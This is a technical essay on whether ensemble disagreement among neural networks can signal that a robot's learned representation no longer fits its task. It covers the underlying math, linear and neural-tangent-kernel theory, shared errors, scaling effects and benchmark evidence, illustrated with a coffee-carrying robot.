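# Ensemble disagreement as a sign that a robot's learned representation no longer fits its task

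## What ensemble disagreement is, and why a robot might rely on it

Ensemble disagreement measures how much several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points differ in their answers to the same input. The networks tend to give similar answers on inputs like the training data and different answers elsewhere, so high disagreement can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Some robot learning researchers also take it as evidence that the robot's *representation*, its learned summary of a scene, omits or distorts something that matters for the task.

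A home robot that carries coffee across a room might have learned to compute the cup's angle and its distance to the table, so it can keep the coffee level and low. If it has learned no feature for the cup's distance to a laptop, it may well carry the coffee straight over the keyboard. Researchers have built versions of this robot. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a real arm learned from a simulated person to stay close to a table, keep clear of a laptop and hold a cup upright. In some runs, one of the features needed for these behaviours was missing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had a person teach an arm the missing laptop-distance feature.

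### Representations that fit and representations that do not

A robot predicts, scores or chooses its actions from its representation. The representation may be a list of named features, such as cup angle, or an embedding, which is a vector of numbers that a network learns all together and that need not have names. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, write φ_R for the function that turns the robot's observations into its representation, and φ_H for the corresponding function in the head of the person who sets the task. They score the alignment of the two as

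$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)-\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over all sequences of states **s**, and **o**_R and **o**_H are what the robot and the person observe of each sequence. F is a matrix of weights. The last term penalizes a representation for its size, which discourages irrelevant features. Informally, the score is high if a weighted sum of a few robot features can reproduce whatever the person pays attention to. The owner of the coffee pays attention to cup angle, table distance and laptop distance. The robot's features reproduce the first two exactly, but no weighting of angle and height yields the distance to a laptop, so that part of the error remains.

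A representation is *misaligned* if it omits or distorts something that the task, or the person who set it, depends on. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) distinguish omission from distortion because they require different repairs. For example, a robot with no laptop feature needs a new one, but if its cup-angle feature works only for straight-sided mugs, it needs more data on that feature.

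The mismatch can be there from the first day or grow after training, which is called *drift*. One cause of drift is a change in the world or the user. Bobu and Peng mention a robot that was free to break mugs in the laboratory and then moves into a home, a mug shaped like an octopus, and a change from an owner who wants coffee fast to one who wants none spilled. The other cause is further training. Retraining the robot to load a dishwasher adjusts weights that may also compute the cup's angle, so the angle feature can get worse even though nothing in the house has changed.

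These cases differ in what a monitor could detect. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct output unchanged. The octopus mug is an example if it should still be carried upright and low. With the new owner, the camera images stay the same but the correct action changes, so a monitor that receives only the images cannot detect the difference.

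The robot cannot compute ψ directly, because φ_H is in the owner's head, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues say they have no practical method for solving their optimization problem. Disagreement is appealing because the robot can calculate it on every camera frame without asking anyone for input.

### How to compute disagreement

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, called *members*, that have the same design. Engineers train them on the same data, but start each from different random weights and present the examples in a different order. Suppose each member in the cup robot takes the camera image as input, forms its own version of the representation and outputs a movement. A member's output is generally unconstrained away from the training data, as Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) explains, so different members give different answers, often with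 high confidence.

For a continuous output the usual score is the variance of the members' outputs μ_1, …, μ_M around their mean μ̄:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose each member of the ensemble outputs the number of centimetres to raise the cup. Three members that output 9, 10 and 11 have a mean of 10 and a variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Three members that output 4, 10 and 16 have the same mean and a variance of (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. A robot that acts on the mean raises the cup 10 centimetres in both cases, and only the variance differs.

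D is meant to capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. A robot that has never handled a glass cup has plenty of it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves: if people sometimes jog the robot's arm, a thousand more recordings will not make the next spill predictable. A member can estimate this second kind by itself, by giving a variance σ_m² along with its mean. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, merge the members into one distribution, and a line of algebra splits the variance of that distribution in two:

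$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2)-\bar\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2 + D$$

The total variance is the members' average noise estimate plus their disagreement. If every member in the example estimates a noise variance of 4, the total is 4.67 in the calm case and 28 in the other.

When the members choose among classes, the same separation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. With two classes it runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for even odds. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

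$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

This is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member. Suppose three members predict whether the coffee will spill. If all three give a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so I is zero because the members agree, although each is uncertain. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is again 0.5, with 1 bit of entropy, but the separate entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47. Their mean is 0.65, so I is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) of the members from their average. This sum equals M times I, here 1.06 bits, so it ranks inputs in the same order as I when the ensemble size is fixed.

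### From disagreement to misalignment

As a working definition, an input is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. Sinha and colleagues note that roboticists have not agreed on a precise definition. They also distinguish a change in the source of the inputs from the limits of a particular trained model. A model can fail on a rare input from the same distribution as its training data because the finite training set held few examples like it. Ensemble disagreement measures the model's limits, and people then treat it as evidence about the input's source.

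Bobu and Peng's stated intuition is that disagreement among identically trained networks is a sign that the input is out of distribution "and therefore the learned representation is misaligned". Most of the difficulty is in the second step, from an unfamiliar input to a misaligned representation. Anyone can test whether disagreement indicates an unfamiliar input by using a benchmark, without a robot or its owner. But whether the representation is misaligned depends on what somebody cares about, which a benchmark of unfamiliar images can't establish.

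Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training set, while a representation is misaligned relative to a person and a task. The formula for ψ doesn't include how often an observation appeared in training. So neither property implies the other, and the cup robot can be in any of four situations.

| | The representation fits this delivery | The representation is misaligned for this delivery |
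|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The usual mug, the usual table and no laptop. Cup angle and table distance are all that matters. | The usual mug and table, with a laptop that also stood in the training scenes. The owner wants coffee kept away from it, and the robot has no feature for that. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | An octopus-shaped mug. It looks like nothing in the training data, but the robot still measures its angle and height correctly. | The first laptop the robot has ever met. The image is new, and the distance that the owner cares about is missing from the representation. |

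Suppose disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly. It still stays low for the laptop that was always there, and the coffee goes over the keyboard with every member in agreement. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that all members make in the same way. Disagreement rises for the octopus mug, which the robot would have handled fine, so this is a *false alarm*. Only the first-ever laptop raises an alarm that is warranted. Even then, the alarm is correct somewhat by luck, because the members disagree over the strange image and not over the missing distance to the laptop. If their only inputs were the cup's angle and height, they would get the same two numbers with or without the laptop and could not react to it.

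Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries. Its representation fits the task in 85 of them, of which 70 are familiar and 15 unfamiliar, and is misaligned in the other 15, of which 10 are familiar and 5 unfamiliar. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity raises 20 alarms, only 5 of them for real misalignment, and misses the 10 familiar deliveries where the representation is misaligned. A better ensemble would not help, because the detector already identifies unfamiliar deliveries perfectly. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on how often the new things in a house are also the things the representation lacks.

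This plausibly happens often, because designers collect training scenes that show what they expect to matter. If an object never appears in those scenes, quite likely nobody taught the robot a feature for it. A laptop, for example, can be missing from both the data and the representation because the designers didn't expect it to matter. This argument applies to new objects but not to new preferences about familiar ones, which are mostly what a change of owner brings.

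### Where the idea came from

Ensemble disagreement was first used to choose which questions a learner should ask. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained a committee of learners on the same examples, then asked a teacher about an input on which the committee split evenly. In their simplest case, the teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and says whether a queried number is above or below it. Each committee member is a random guess from the interval that the answers so far still allow. A query that half the members place above the hidden number and half below tends to cut that interval near its middle, and an exact halving gives one bit of information. The error falls exponentially with the number of examples when the committee is used to choose queries, but only as an inverse power of that number when queries are chosen at random.

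This origin is an awkward fit for the later use. In their simulations, Seung and colleagues drew inputs from the ordinary input distribution until they found one that split the committee, so the inputs they selected were informative but still in-distribution. They also assumed that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the teacher's rule exactly, so the correct rule is always among the allowed rules that the committee splits over. A robot without a laptop feature violates that assumption, because no rule it can form from cup angle and table distance matches the owner's, however many questions it asks.

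In a paper at the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues turned ensembles of neural networks into a general tool for measuring uncertainty. They used five networks by default and trained each on the whole data set, starting from random weights and shuffling the data. An older way to make the networks differ is to give each one its own random resample of the data, but this worsened the results. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

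To test unfamiliar inputs, they trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction was higher on the letters, and it grew as they added members. That entropy measures total uncertainty, H(p̄) in the notation above, not disagreement alone. They also inspected examples for disagreement and found that the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, even though the networks had never seen that class.

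Robotics researchers adopted the method soon afterwards, at first to decide whether a learner or an expert should control a system. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) modified DAgger, a training procedure in which the two share control and the expert's actions become new training data. In the modified version, the learner acts only if its average action is close enough to the expert's and the variance across the ensemble, which they call doubt, is below a threshold. Otherwise the expert acts. They reported safer operation and better learning than with other forms of DAgger on an inverted pendulum and a simulated running robot.

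Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts avoid dangerous states, so a state unlike those in the expert's data is more likely to be near danger. This is reasonable for a pendulum with a competent expert. Bobu and Peng infer misalignment from unfamiliarity instead of risk, which needs a separate argument. For the ensemble method, they cite the deep-ensembles paper and *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* by Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), who concluded from driving data that ensembles might not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

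### What the robot can do after an alarm

Suppose the owner pushes the arm aside as it nears the laptop, and the robot's misalignment alarm goes off. The robot would normally learn from the push. Bobu and Peng list three responses. The robot can discard the push, which keeps it from learning anything false, but it will take the same path next time. It can give the push less weight, in proportion to how confident it is that its representation can explain the push. But its representation includes only cup angle and distance from the table, so it will still learn something wrong about one of those, just more weakly. Or it can stop and ask the owner to repair the representation before it learns anything more about the task.

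Asking is the only one of the three that can add the missing feature. In the method of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, the owner guides the arm outwards from directly above the laptop, and the robot learns a distance-to-laptop feature from a few such movements. This takes the owner some effort each time, and the effort achieves little after a false alarm over an octopus mug. The robot also has to know whether to ask for a new feature or more examples of an old one, and a disagreement score is a single number that does not distinguish between them. Bobu and Peng leave that as an open problem. The other main family of detectors at least starts from the person's push, and estimates confidence from how well the known features explain it.

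## Theory: when identically trained networks disagree and when they cannot

All members of an ensemble fit the same training data, so they can disagree only where those data don't determine the prediction. For a linear model, simple algebra gives the exact amount of disagreement. It depends on how the new input relates to the training inputs and on the size of the random starting weights, which engineers normally choose to make training stable rather than to express uncertainty.

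### A linear model, worked through

Suppose each member predicts with a weighted sum of features, xᵀw. The rows of a matrix X hold the training inputs and y holds the correct outputs. Gradient descent starts from random weights w₀ and reduces the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖². Its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of training inputs, so each step can only move the weights in directions that the training data contain. Any part of w₀ at right angles to all the training inputs stays as it was. If training continues until the error is zero, the weights end at

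$$w_\infty = X^{+}y + (I-X^{+}X)\,w_0$$

Here X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, and X⁺y is the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the data exactly. The matrix P = I − X⁺X keeps only the part of a vector that is orthogonal to every training input.

The first term is the same for every member, and the second differs because each member has its own w₀. If the entries of w₀ are independent with mean zero and variance σ₀², the variance of the members' predictions at x is

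$$V(x) = \sigma_0^2\,x^{T}(I-X^{+}X)\,x = \sigma_0^2\,\lVert Px\rVert^2$$

The disagreement D of a real ensemble approaches V as the ensemble grows. With M members, D averages (M − 1)/M of V, so with five members it averages 80% of V.

The factor ‖Px‖² measures how much of the new input lies outside the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all inputs one can build by scaling and adding them. This is narrower than being out of distribution. If you double every feature of a training scene, the result may be very unlikely under the training distribution, but it is still in the span, so V is zero. Once the training inputs span every direction, the members agree on any new input, however far it is from the training data. This agreement is harmless if the true rule is linear, because every member has then learned it, but if the rule is nonlinear, they all extrapolate with the same wrong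 linear function.

The other factor, σ₀², does not depend on the task. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) compares V with the variance that an exact Bayesian calculation would give. If the entries of the true weights have prior variance τ², the correct remaining variance at x is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore (σ₀/τ)² times the correct value, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large or small. Young simulated ensembles of 256 members with 60 features and 20 training examples. Their variance followed the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%, and it crossed the correct value only where σ₀ equalled τ.

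Still, both variances are proportional to ‖Px‖², so in this setting the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Bayesian calculation does, although the scale of its variance is arbitrary. Weight decay, a common training option that pulls all weights towards zero, destroys the ranking too, because it shrinks the leftover part of w₀ to nothing and members that train to convergence become identical.

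### A shortcut that every member learns

Suppose the cup robot has two features, whether a laptop is on the table and whether the desk lamp is on. In the training scenes, the owner always switched the lamp on to use the laptop, so the two features were always equal. The robot must learn how wide a detour to make, which is 1 if there is a laptop and 0 if there isn't. The target equals the first feature, so the true weights are (1, 0).

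These weights fit the data no better than (0, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 1. The smallest pair that fits is (½, ½), so the average member gives the lamp a weight of ½. When the lamp is on and there is no laptop, x = (0, 1). The correct detour is then 0, but the ensemble's mean is 0.5. The part of x outside the training span is (−½, ½), which has a squared length of ½. With σ₀ = 0.1, the standard deviation across members is 0.1 × √½, or about 0.07, so the mean's error is about seven times the standard deviation.

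In the opposite case, with a laptop on the table and the lamp off, the robot makes only half the detour it should, which puts the laptop at greater risk. The ensemble's spread is again 0.07.

In general, the mean prediction has an error of xᵀPw\*, up to sign, where w\* are the true weights. The error therefore depends on the true weights in the directions that training never covered, while the spread depends on the random initial weights in those directions. Lowering σ₀ to 0.001 reduces the spread to 0.0007 but leaves the error at 0.5.

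Disagreement still works as an alarm here. The members agree perfectly on the training scenes, so a threshold of 0.05 would catch both new ones. But anyone who reads the spread as an error bar, and concludes that the right detour is 0.5 ± 0.07, will be badly misled. Real networks also differ a little on familiar scenes, so a spread of 0.07 may not stand out.

### Why low disagreement does not imply low error

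Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the disagreement among an ensemble's networks its *ambiguity* and used it to estimate the ensemble's error. The identity behind their method holds for any correct answer y. Write each member's error as (μ_m − μ̄) + (μ̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

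$$(\bar\mu-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2 - D$$

The squared error of the ensemble's mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, D. If three members output heights of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres for the robot to raise a cup, D is 0.67. If the owner wants 10, the average squared error is also 0.67 and the mean is exactly right. If the owner wants 20, the average squared error is 100.67 and the mean's squared error is 100. D is the same in both cases because its formula does not include y, the height the owner wants.

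Krogh and Vedelsby used cross-validation on labelled examples to estimate the missing term, and combined it with the ambiguity. A robot in an unfamiliar scene has no label for that scene, so it can compute only D.

The identity does guarantee that the members' average squared error is at least D, because the squared error of their mean can't be negative. If the members output 4, 10 and 16, D is 24, so their average squared error is at least 24 squared centimetres, whatever the owner wants. But their mean may still be perfect, and then the disagreement is a false alarm for a robot that acts on the mean. The guarantee also assumes a single correct answer. If the arm may pass the laptop on either side, half the members might steer left and half right, all correctly, and the mean would take the coffee straight over the keyboard.

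### How far the result carries to neural networks

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but a very wide one is almost linear over the short distance that its weights move in training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this fact to write down what a member of an ensemble computes after training. The *neural tangent kernel* Θ(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are to the network during training: it is the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, at x and at x′. In the limit of infinite width the kernel is the same for all members and stays constant throughout training. A member that starts as the random function f₀ then ends as

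$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta_{x\mathcal X}\Theta_{\mathcal X\mathcal X}^{-1}\,y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x)-\Theta_{x\mathcal X}\Theta_{\mathcal X\mathcal X}^{-1}f_0(\mathcal X)\Big]$$

where 𝒳 is the set of training inputs. The first term is common to all members. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function after training has corrected it at the training inputs and carried the correction over to x. The correction carries over well to inputs that the kernel rates as similar, so there the members agree. For a linear model the kernel is xᵀx′ and the bracket becomes xᵀPw₀, the same leftover as before.

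The linear result still holds, but similarity under the kernel replaces the span of the inputs. An octopus-shaped mug causes disagreement if the network's gradients for it differ from those for ordinary mugs, regardless of how strange it looks to a person.

The theory holds only for infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss and very small steps. The kernel never changes, so these networks learn no new features. This is a serious gap for studying misaligned representations, because those representations are learned.

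*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) extends the analysis to wide networks of finite width and traces the variance to two sources. The first is the random starting function, whose contribution remains at infinite width. The second is randomness in the kernel, which makes members of finite width differ slightly in which inputs they treat as similar. Its contribution falls in proportion to 1/width. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the variance from the starting function varied with distance from the training points, while the variance from the kernel varied with the angle to them. An ensemble's variance therefore combines two different measures of unfamiliarity. The paper reports that removing one source can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

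The kernel's share of the variance can be interpreted as a measure of how much a prediction would change if the network were larger. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models in which only the last layer learns, starting from zero, on top of fixed random features. The starting function is then zero, so all the disagreement comes from the features. Dern et al. prove that if each model has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model.

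If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, this quantity is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The features that common neural networks compute are not Gaussian. In a numerical example with such features, the ensemble variance and the Gaussian-process variance differed substantially across the range of inputs.

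Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had already found the same pattern in image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They note that the ambiguity decomposition also holds for the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, so the members' disagreement on an image equals the ensemble's improvement over a typical member on that image. They compared an ensemble of four networks with a single larger network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on one small network, largely on the same images.

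This makes disagreement weaker evidence that an image is unfamiliar. Small networks can disagree about a familiar but difficult image simply because they are too small to handle it well. In that case, collecting more pictures of similar scenes may help less than using a bigger network.

### Two changes that disagreement cannot register

No amount of width or good initialization helps in two situations, and the proofs are short.

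Suppose all members share one encoder e and have separate output layers g_m, so that μ_m(x) = g_m(e(x)). If the encoder maps a new input a and a familiar input b to the same point, then g_m(e(a)) = g_m(e(b)) for every m. It follows that D(a) = D(b), and the same holds for any other score computed from the members' answers. For example, if the encoder discards everything about laptops, the first laptop the robot sees gets the same score as an empty table, and that score is probably low.

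An encoder that maps the two inputs to nearly the same point causes almost the same problem. If the points are a distance δ apart and no output layer's answer changes by more than L per unit of distance, then each member's answer changes by at most Lδ between the two inputs, and so does the standard deviation across members.

Training can cause encoders to merge inputs in this way. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes *feature collapse*, in which a network's intermediate features become more alike during training, leading to overconfident predictions. If every member has its own encoder, the proof no longer applies, because it would require all the encoders to merge the same two inputs. The problem can still remain in part. If no training label depended on laptops, training did not push any member to keep information about them, and whatever information a member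 does keep is due to its random starting weights. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a learned simulator for robots, compares members that share their early layers with members trained separately. Separate training roughly halved the overconfidence of long-range predictions, but the predictions were still about five times overconfident.

The other situation is a change in what the person wants. D(x) depends only on the input and the members' weights, which depend only on the old training data and the random initializations. D doesn't depend on what the current owner wants, so the same camera image gives the same D, as it did for the owner who wanted the cup raised 20 centimetres instead of 10.

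The proof shows only that the robot cannot detect a purely private change of mind by comparing its networks' outputs for an unchanged scene. It does not cover changes in the inputs. A new owner may bring new furniture, and if the networks take spoken instructions as input, the new owner's instructions may be unfamiliar too. The proof also does not cover retraining on the new owner's corrections, which changes the weights and can therefore change D.

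### Errors that all members share

The lamp example shows a general weakness of ensemble disagreement, which estimates variance but not bias. In an ensemble so large that adding members no longer moves its mean, the *bias* is the error of that mean and the *variance* is the scatter of members around it.

Bias can even be counted as noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) tests a deep ensemble of networks with a systematic error on artificial data with almost no noise. The members estimated high aleatoric uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. This probably happens because each member learns its noise estimate σ_m² from its training errors and can't distinguish errors caused by noise from those caused by its own inability to fit the data. When total variance is split into noise plus D, the shared error is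 therefore counted in the noise term. A robot that stops to ask only when D is high would attribute this error to noise and continue without asking.

Young proves that disagreement can go to zero among well-trained networks even when their uncertainty is entirely a lack of knowledge. Suppose half of all owners want coffee kept away from laptops, half don't care, and an owner's behavior in rooms without a laptop doesn't reveal which. An engineer trains networks on the records of many households to predict a new owner's wishes from a record of that owner's past deliveries. If the record contains no laptop, the best possible prediction is a 50% chance that the owner wants coffee kept away from laptops. Every well-trained network makes this prediction, so they don't disagree, even though the owner could resolve the uncertainty by answering one question.

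In Young's simulation of a slightly noisier version of this problem, the missing knowledge would have removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty throughout training. The disagreement of eight small networks, measured by mutual information, fell from 0.33 bits near the start of training to 0.0005 bits at the end, so better training made disagreement a worse sign of the missing knowledge. The entropy of the averaged prediction would still be high, so a robot that monitored total uncertainty would have a reason to ask.

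The example also complicates the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data could reduce. A thousand more deliveries in rooms without laptops would not reduce the robot's uncertainty, but a single answer about a laptop would remove almost all of it. Young therefore argues that one has to specify which data. The robot's owner can't tell from a high uncertainty score alone whether to record more of the same deliveries or to show the robot something different.

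Some network designs make ensemble members more likely to agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that combine information from neighbouring points in a graph, which smooths their outputs. Under covariate shift their errors grew, but the members had converged to such similar functions that ensembling improved their prediction scores by less than 3%.

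### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. The average of M independent networks has 1/M the variance of a single network, so the disagreement between such averages tends to zero as M grows. The total disagreement among the underlying networks stays the same, but it is now within the groups, so comparing group averages does not detect it.

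He tested this by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The classifiers had learned to recognize animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on the house numbers fell sharply and became somewhat worse at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Kirsch then suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble inside, because its layers average over many units. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would be like an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks did disagree less, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while their accuracy held steady. Kirsch also picked ten different subnetworks out of one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement.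 He considers this consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

Kirsch seems to be wrong that infinitely wide members all converge to the same function and so stop disagreeing. In He and colleagues' formula, the bracket still contains the random starting function at infinite width. Disagreement vanishes in that limit only if the starting functions are all zero or something else removes their randomness. Kobayashi and colleagues' split between the two sources of disagreement is a better guide, because width removes the kernel's contribution but not the starting function's.

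Lower disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. In Kirsch's digit experiment, the wider ensembles were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though their scores were lower on both. Earlier work that Kirsch cites found that detection got markedly worse on a harder image set, so the result doesn't generalize. But the digit case shows, as the linear model did, that the level of disagreement can change without a matching change in how well it ranks inputs. A threshold that an engineer tuned on a small network would then be too high for a larger one, and the robot would miss unfamiliar inputs that the scores could still distinguish from familiar ones.

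The more recent evidence on model size comes from language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable error into a visible part, which is the members' disagreement and is removed by averaging them, and an invisible part, which remains in the average. This is the ambiguity decomposition with logarithmic loss in place of squared error. Across several families of models, the visible part fell with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible part fell faster. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted exponents are 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part, so a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement by about 24% and the invisible error by about 47%.

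On these figures, ensembles of larger models disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of the models' avoidable error. Some of the disagreement disappears because the larger models have learned more, which is a reasonable answer to the worry about collapse. That answer is weaker for a robot than it sounds, because the share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error no model could avoid, and the figures are averages over text, which are weak evidence of whether a particular unfamiliar scene will cause disagreement.

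Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much disagreement is lost when members share part of their training. In the linear model, members with the same w₀ end up identical. The researchers also separated small language models at several points in training and fitted a curve to the lost disagreement. The curve predicts that members lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independent members if they separate halfway through training, and about 82% if they separate with a tenth of training left. Training only a small set of added weights after the separation reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The same concern applies to ensembles of robot policies fine-tuned from one base policy.

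### The Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) give a more favourable account in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They argue that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian *posterior predictive*, which is the average prediction of all possible settings of the weights, each counted according to how plausible it is given the data and prior beliefs. On this reading, the members are a few samples of plausible explanations, and their disagreement is a rough estimate of what the data leave undecided.

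In the linear model, this is right when the starting weights have the same spread as one's prior beliefs about the true weights (σ₀ = τ). The members are then exact samples from the posterior. In the lamp example with τ = 1, the correct standard deviation is 0.71, which is larger than the error of 0.5. So a defender can say that the method is sound and that the ensemble failed there because someone chose σ₀ = 0.1.

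The defence has to be modified for wide networks. He and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit under squared error, an ordinary ensemble has no posterior interpretation because the covariance of the starting function differs from the kernel that governs training. That covariance lacks the variance associated with the weights before the last layer. They supply the missing variance by adding to each member a random function that training can't change, which makes the modified members samples from a proper posterior. The change adds almost no computation, and the modified ensembles outperformed ordinary ones in several tests on unfamiliar data. Standard ensembles had already beaten the existing Bayesian networks in earlier comparisons, which suggests that ensembles can work well even when their justification is imperfect.

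This answers the complaint about scale, at least for networks wide enough for the theory to apply and priors that someone has reason to believe. It doesn't remove the two limits. An exact posterior over functions of the cup's angle and height still gives the same answer whether or not there is a laptop on the table. And if no setting of the weights expresses the true rule, more data make the posterior concentrate more and more on the best of the wrong rules.

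A change of owner is different, because a Bayesian can include the possibility in the model. The robot would then be somewhat unsure about the owner's wishes on every delivery. But until the owner does something the robot can observe, it would be exactly as unsure with the new owner as with the old one.

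## Benchmark experiments: does disagreement pick out unfamiliar inputs?

In theory, the members of an ensemble disagree about an input if it differs from the training data in ways that affect their gradients. Only experiments can show whether the inputs that people would call unfamiliar differ in those ways. The usual experiment needs no robot. Researchers train an ensemble on one collection of images, then check whether disagreement scores are higher for images from a different collection than for new images from the same one.

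### How the test works

Most papers report two numbers. One is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar images score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so the arbitrary scale of the starting weights, which made the ensemble's variance a poor error bar in the linear model, is not a problem here.

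*FPR@95*, the false-positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass without an alarm when the researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. Lower is better. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 deliveries, 100 of them in unfamiliar scenes, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. It raises an alarm in 40 of the unfamiliar scenes and in 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are for unfamiliar scenes. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a robot whose detector has a respectable benchmark score can still stop mostly in familiar scenes.

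The results also depend on which unfamiliar images are used. Some test sets keep the training classes but alter the pictures, with blur or fog for example, which is called a *covariate shift*. Others contain classes the network has never seen, so every answer it can give is wrong. This is called a *semantic shift*. An octopus-shaped mug is closer to a covariate shift, while the first laptop a robot sees is closer to a semantic shift.

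### Early successes and a missing control

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had an early success with ensembles in 2017, using digits for training and letters as the unfamiliar images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods under dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Abe and colleagues summarize the early work as showing that ensembles are less overconfident than the alternatives on shifted data.

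These results were about the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, though, and not about disagreement alone. Abe and colleagues separated disagreement from the members' own uncertainty as the entropy formula does, but for a vector p of class probabilities they used U(p) = 1 − Σp_c² in place of entropy:

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,c}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)$$

If three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the coffee will spill, the total uncertainty is 0.5. Disagreement between the members accounts for 0.21 of this, and the average of their own uncertainties accounts for the other 0.29.

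The experiments tested ten ensembles of five networks each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three ensembles on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The unfamiliar images all belonged to the same classes as the training data. Some were collected by researchers repeating the original procedure, some came from other sources, and some were corrupted copies.

Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as expected. Abe and colleagues then compared only images on which the members' individual uncertainties had the same average. Disagreement on these familiar and shifted images was nearly identical, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So disagreement rose on shifted images because the individual networks were less sure about more of them. Once you know how unsure the networks are, their disagreement adds almost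 no information about whether an image is shifted.

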